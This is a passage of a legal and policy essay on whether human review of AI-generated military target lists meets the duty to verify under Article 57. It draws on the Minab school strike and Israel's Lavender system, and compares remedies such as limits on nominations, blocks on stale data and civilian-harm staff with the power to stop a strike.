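The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but in a legal analysis of the Minab strike, Orenstein treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined it. The duty applies to planners as well as the commander, so the commander's final approval is not enough for an army to meet it. According to Orenstein, Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander shared responsibility for checking the Minab target.

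"Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances at the time, according to Völkerrechtsblog. What is feasible depends on the information, time and technical means available, so there is no fixed list of checks. A commander may rely on intelligence from others but must still assess how reliable it is. According to a review of NATO's 1999 bombing prepared for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, commanders must also set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. That duty weakens an army's claim that proper checks were impossible if it had cut the staff who could do them.

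Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. In the US view, an attack is lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. Orenstein holds that a sincere but negligent belief does not make an attack on a school lawful, though it may reduce the blame. Failing to take reasonable steps to check is a separate violation, whatever the commander believed.

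A mistake about a target's identity also affects other legal judgments. Voss, in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, lists three decisions that rely on intelligence: whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and which precautions to take. Planners who believed the Minab school was a naval building had no reason to count the children inside or to wait until the evening.

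### Can a score count as verification?

A machine's score can be evidence. Article 57 doesn't require evidence to come from a person, and commanders have long relied on radar. But an officer who reads a score of 87 and approves the target hasn't checked whether the score is right. Any verification must already have been done by whoever tested the program or checked its data.

Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders' duty to verify covers the reliability of the AI as well as the target. On this reading, having a person present does not meet the duty if an opaque or poorly validated system shaped what that person saw. Andersin similarly concludes that commanders need more technical knowledge and enough time to check the targets that software generates.

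The law sets no minimum accuracy for a list. The protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but this can't mean that they need complete certainty, which is rare in war. Article 57 is more helpful because it requires them to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. If a list is 99 per cent accurate and a ten-minute phone call would expose most of the remaining errors, the call is still feasible. High average accuracy is therefore a poor reason to skip a quick check, though it may justify skipping one that would take weeks.

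### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Whether 20 seconds is too short depends on whether somebody in the chain had verified the target and whether more checking was feasible. No rule makes it too short in itself. If B.'s account is right, the only check on an alleged junior militant's identity was confirming that he was male, which could not show that he was a fighter. The Israeli military denies approving targets this way.

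The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time to review targets, and doubts that they could have done so diligently. At that rate, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target. That is little time to examine a building full of people, though it is far longer than 20 seconds, and the military had probably approved some of the targets before the war.

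Cox, the former US military lawyer who replied to Elliott, says that a legal review of every file is good practice but not always possible in a large war. The objection is fair, because Article 57 doesn't mention lawyers and a trained analyst can verify a target without one. But Cox also took part in thousands of these reviews and says that on several occasions raising a concern prevented a strike that would undoubtedly have killed or injured civilians. An army that skips the reviews would presumably carry out some strikes that a review would have prevented.

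Cox's objection also leaves open who checked that the man was a militant. Further checks seem to have been feasible, since the officers described attacks on men at home, and before the war soldiers had needed human-derived intelligence to confirm Lavender's suggestions. Israel could answer that it was under rocket fire and could not investigate thousands of people quickly. That might justify a hurried strike on a rocket crew, but it is a weaker reason to bomb the home of someone whose role nobody had checked, because the commander could have left him on the list until an analyst had time. If the officers' account is accurate, the practice is hard to reconcile with Article 57.

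### The warnings at Minab

The case for a violation is stronger at Minab, where the United States had chosen a fixed target in advance. Orenstein finds it difficult to reconcile using years-old data with doing everything feasible, because unclassified satellite images showed that the building had become a school. Amnesty International (2026) called the apparent reliance on outdated intelligence a serious violation.

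Both analyses date from March. If commanders also bypassed warnings that the intelligence needed re-vetting, as CNN's sources allege, they would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known a check was missing. The backlog of old records would be a weak excuse because they could have left the unchecked sites out of the first wave.

Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, raises the possibility that Iran also broke the law by failing to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians. Amnesty International agrees that Iran should not have put a school next to a military compound. But under the protocol, one side's violation does not release the other from its duty to verify.

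A violation of the law of war is not necessarily a war crime. Orenstein explains that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so negligence is not enough. The United States has not joined that treaty, and its own war crimes statute covers intentional killing but excludes collateral damage. Amnesty International makes a similar distinction. It describes a failure to recognise the school as gross negligence, but says that investigators should treat the strike as a possible war crime if commanders knew a school was next to the compound and attacked without taking feasible precautions.

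The alleged warnings told commanders only that a record was old, not that the building was a school. A prosecutor would probably need evidence that someone suspected it was a school and chose not to check. An officer can therefore approve a target with almost no scrutiny, contribute to a violation of Article 57, and still face little risk of a war crimes conviction, which makes an army's own rules more important.

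### Rules written for autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive can cover software that points out targets as part of a weapon, but it largely doesn't cover a separate program that compiles a target list for a planner. The same image-recognition model could therefore need a senior review in a drone but not in a planning tool that supplies targets to hundreds of drones.

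International law is also unclear about whether decision-support software needs a legal review before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires one for new weapons, means and methods of warfare, and according to Völkerrechtsblog, lawyers disagree about whether the software falls into any of these categories. The duty to verify targets applies either way, but without a prior review, the software may not get a serious legal test until it is used in an actual strike.

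The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI generally. It says states should train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their capabilities and limits, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies directly to someone reviewing a target list. But the declaration isn't binding, and training would not have helped officers whose superiors told them to treat the list as an order.

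United Nations talks have concentrated on weapons that act without an operator. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the UN expert group, defines such a weapon as one that finds, chooses and attacks its target "without intervention by a human operator". The draft asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias, but only for those weapons. If a person must approve each target, the definition doesn't apply, even if that person approves everything within seconds. An army could therefore avoid the proposed rules by keeping a nominal reviewer.

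By August 2026 the draft had detailed provisions on human judgement and control and on testing in realistic conditions, according to the *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wanted two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its reason was that other targets can change, as when a civilian bus carries soldiers one day and only civilians the next. The Minab building had changed in a similar way. A teachers' representative told Amnesty International that it was once the compound's headquarters.

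In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the peace organisation WILPF. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that the expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the text did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

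The review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November did not open those negotiations. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions at these talks require consensus, so any country can block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from the advocacy group Lex International, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate" and that a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared at about 3:30 a.m.

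Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would partly address this by extending Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. But the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague. Unless the Pentagon specified what a reviewer must see and do, officers could still sign target lists unread even if the directive covered them.

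### Every target or the whole system?

People who agree that a human must be responsible still disagree about what that person must examine. Elliott thinks Lavender could have been a useful starting point if the military had employed enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people on its list. On this view, a man the software wrongly lists is safe only if someone examines his case.

The other position is that an army should test the whole system, train commanders to know when to use it, and hold them responsible for the results. Wood and Rebera defend a version of this position and argue that people with good judgment and a basic knowledge of what the system does can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. Turkey took a related position on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, it stated for the record that the UN text doesn't rule out autonomous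 functions within limits that a person has already authorised.

System testing can measure an error rate that signatures alone would not reveal, but individual checks still have value when the test results are good. Suppose a list of 1,000 people is 99 per cent accurate, and an hour of review per person would catch half of the ten errors. The army would spend 200 hours for each mistaken attack it prevented, which seems a reasonable use of time to avoid bombing the wrong family.

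If commanders are seldom punished, command responsibility is also a weak substitute for checking recommendations. A general who accepts a 10 per cent error rate and never learns which recommendations were wrong faces little accountability in practice.

The time available settles much of the disagreement. A crew facing an incoming missile can't investigate each track, so it must rely on earlier testing. For a planned attack on a building, Article 57 is better read as requiring both a tested system and a check of the particular target. Wood and Rebera's own argument supports checking the target, since they point out that software may correctly identify an enemy fighter but miss something that should make a person hesitate to attack.

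### Comparing the remedies

Substantive review needs time, information, authority and a reviewer willing to refuse. Each remedy below helps with only some of these.

| Remedy | What it restores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on nominations per reviewer | Time | Fewer attacks, or more reviewers |
| Block on stale data | Information | Delay, and analysts' hours |
| Two independent sources | Information | Real targets with no second source |
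| Marking algorithmic findings | Information | Tracking sources through every summary |
| Civilian-harm staff who can stop a strike | Authority | Salaries and slower decisions |
| A second AI as checker | Time, sometimes information | Building and testing another system |

Limiting how many nominations each reviewer can handle would make it harder for commanders to raise output by shortening reviews. The UN draft suggests a similar limit on the number of attacks an autonomous weapon can make on its own. However, a reviewer with only a name and a score can't do much with an extra hour. An army would also need different limits for different kinds of target, because a tank on live video and a man in an apartment block shouldn't be reviewed at the same rate. Even then, commanders could get around the limits by assigning unqualified reviewers.

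Blocking strikes based on stale data would enforce what US doctrine, according to Orenstein, already requires. A record's expiry date should depend on how quickly the facts in it can change. A record of a bridge might stay valid for a year, while a link between a phone and a person might last only days in a war. But people can renew a date without learning anything new, and officials reportedly revalidated the Minab site several times. The block would therefore have to stay in place until someone added evidence from outside the old record. Commanders would object that a real target could escape in the meantime. That is a good reason to allow exceptions for urgent threats, but not for a building that has stood in the same place for decades.

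The value of a second source depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose that 100 names on a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that a second source confirms 80 per cent of the right names and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. The army keeps 720 right names and 20 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 10 per cent to less than 3. If the second source draws on the same phone records and confirms 80 per cent of the wrong names too, the army keeps 720 right names and 80 wrong ones, and the error rate stays at 10 per cent. Commanders object that the army loses 180 real militants from the list in both cases, but the independent source also removes 80 wrong names, while the other removes only 20.

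Marking which findings came from an algorithm is probably the easiest remedy, and it would help a commander know which ones to question. But a label may not change how carefully people check, since the West Point cadets responded about equally to advice from algorithms and from human analysts. Readers would also learn little from a label if software had handled nearly every finding. Naming the program and its known weaknesses would be more useful.

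Of these remedies, only giving civilian-harm staff the power to stop a strike would address authority. These staff may also be more willing to refuse if nobody judges them by the number of targets they approve. Elliott wants to clearly separate the people who identify targets from those who plan the attacks, so that the attackers don't decide who should die. Cox replies that the two groups work better together and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. An army could meet both concerns by placing civilian-harm specialists in the targeting team but having them report to someone outside it.

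Commanders might still object that a veto takes away a decision they are legally responsible for. The specialist could instead have the power to suspend the strike until a more senior commander overruled the specialist in writing. This would work only if there were enough specialists, and Amnesty International warned in March that the Trump administration was threatening the Pentagon's programmes for reducing civilian harm.

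A second AI could check every nomination without getting tired, and one with recent images and public listings might well have found the school in Minab. If it read only the same database as the first program, it would probably have repeated the mistake. Wood and Rebera accept machine oversight in some cases but argue that people can respond to situations in ways nobody can codify, since developers would already have put any codifiable ability into the software. This argument is less convincing for machine learning, which developers use partly because they can't write down the rules. A better objection is that reviewers may stop looking once two programs agree, as people did in the used-car experiment. The second AI should therefore have its own data and the task of finding reasons not to attack, and a person should still examine a random sample of the targets it clears.

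All these remedies also depend on who can waive them. Israeli commanders reportedly relaxed their rule on human sources once the war began, and American commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data. Both did so when demand for targets was highest and the checks were most needed. An army could require a more senior officer to approve any waiver and explain it in writing, and could send the record to an outside auditor. Waivers would take longer, so the rule would need an exception for troops under attack. Auditors would have to check how often commanders used that exception for homes and other fixed sites.
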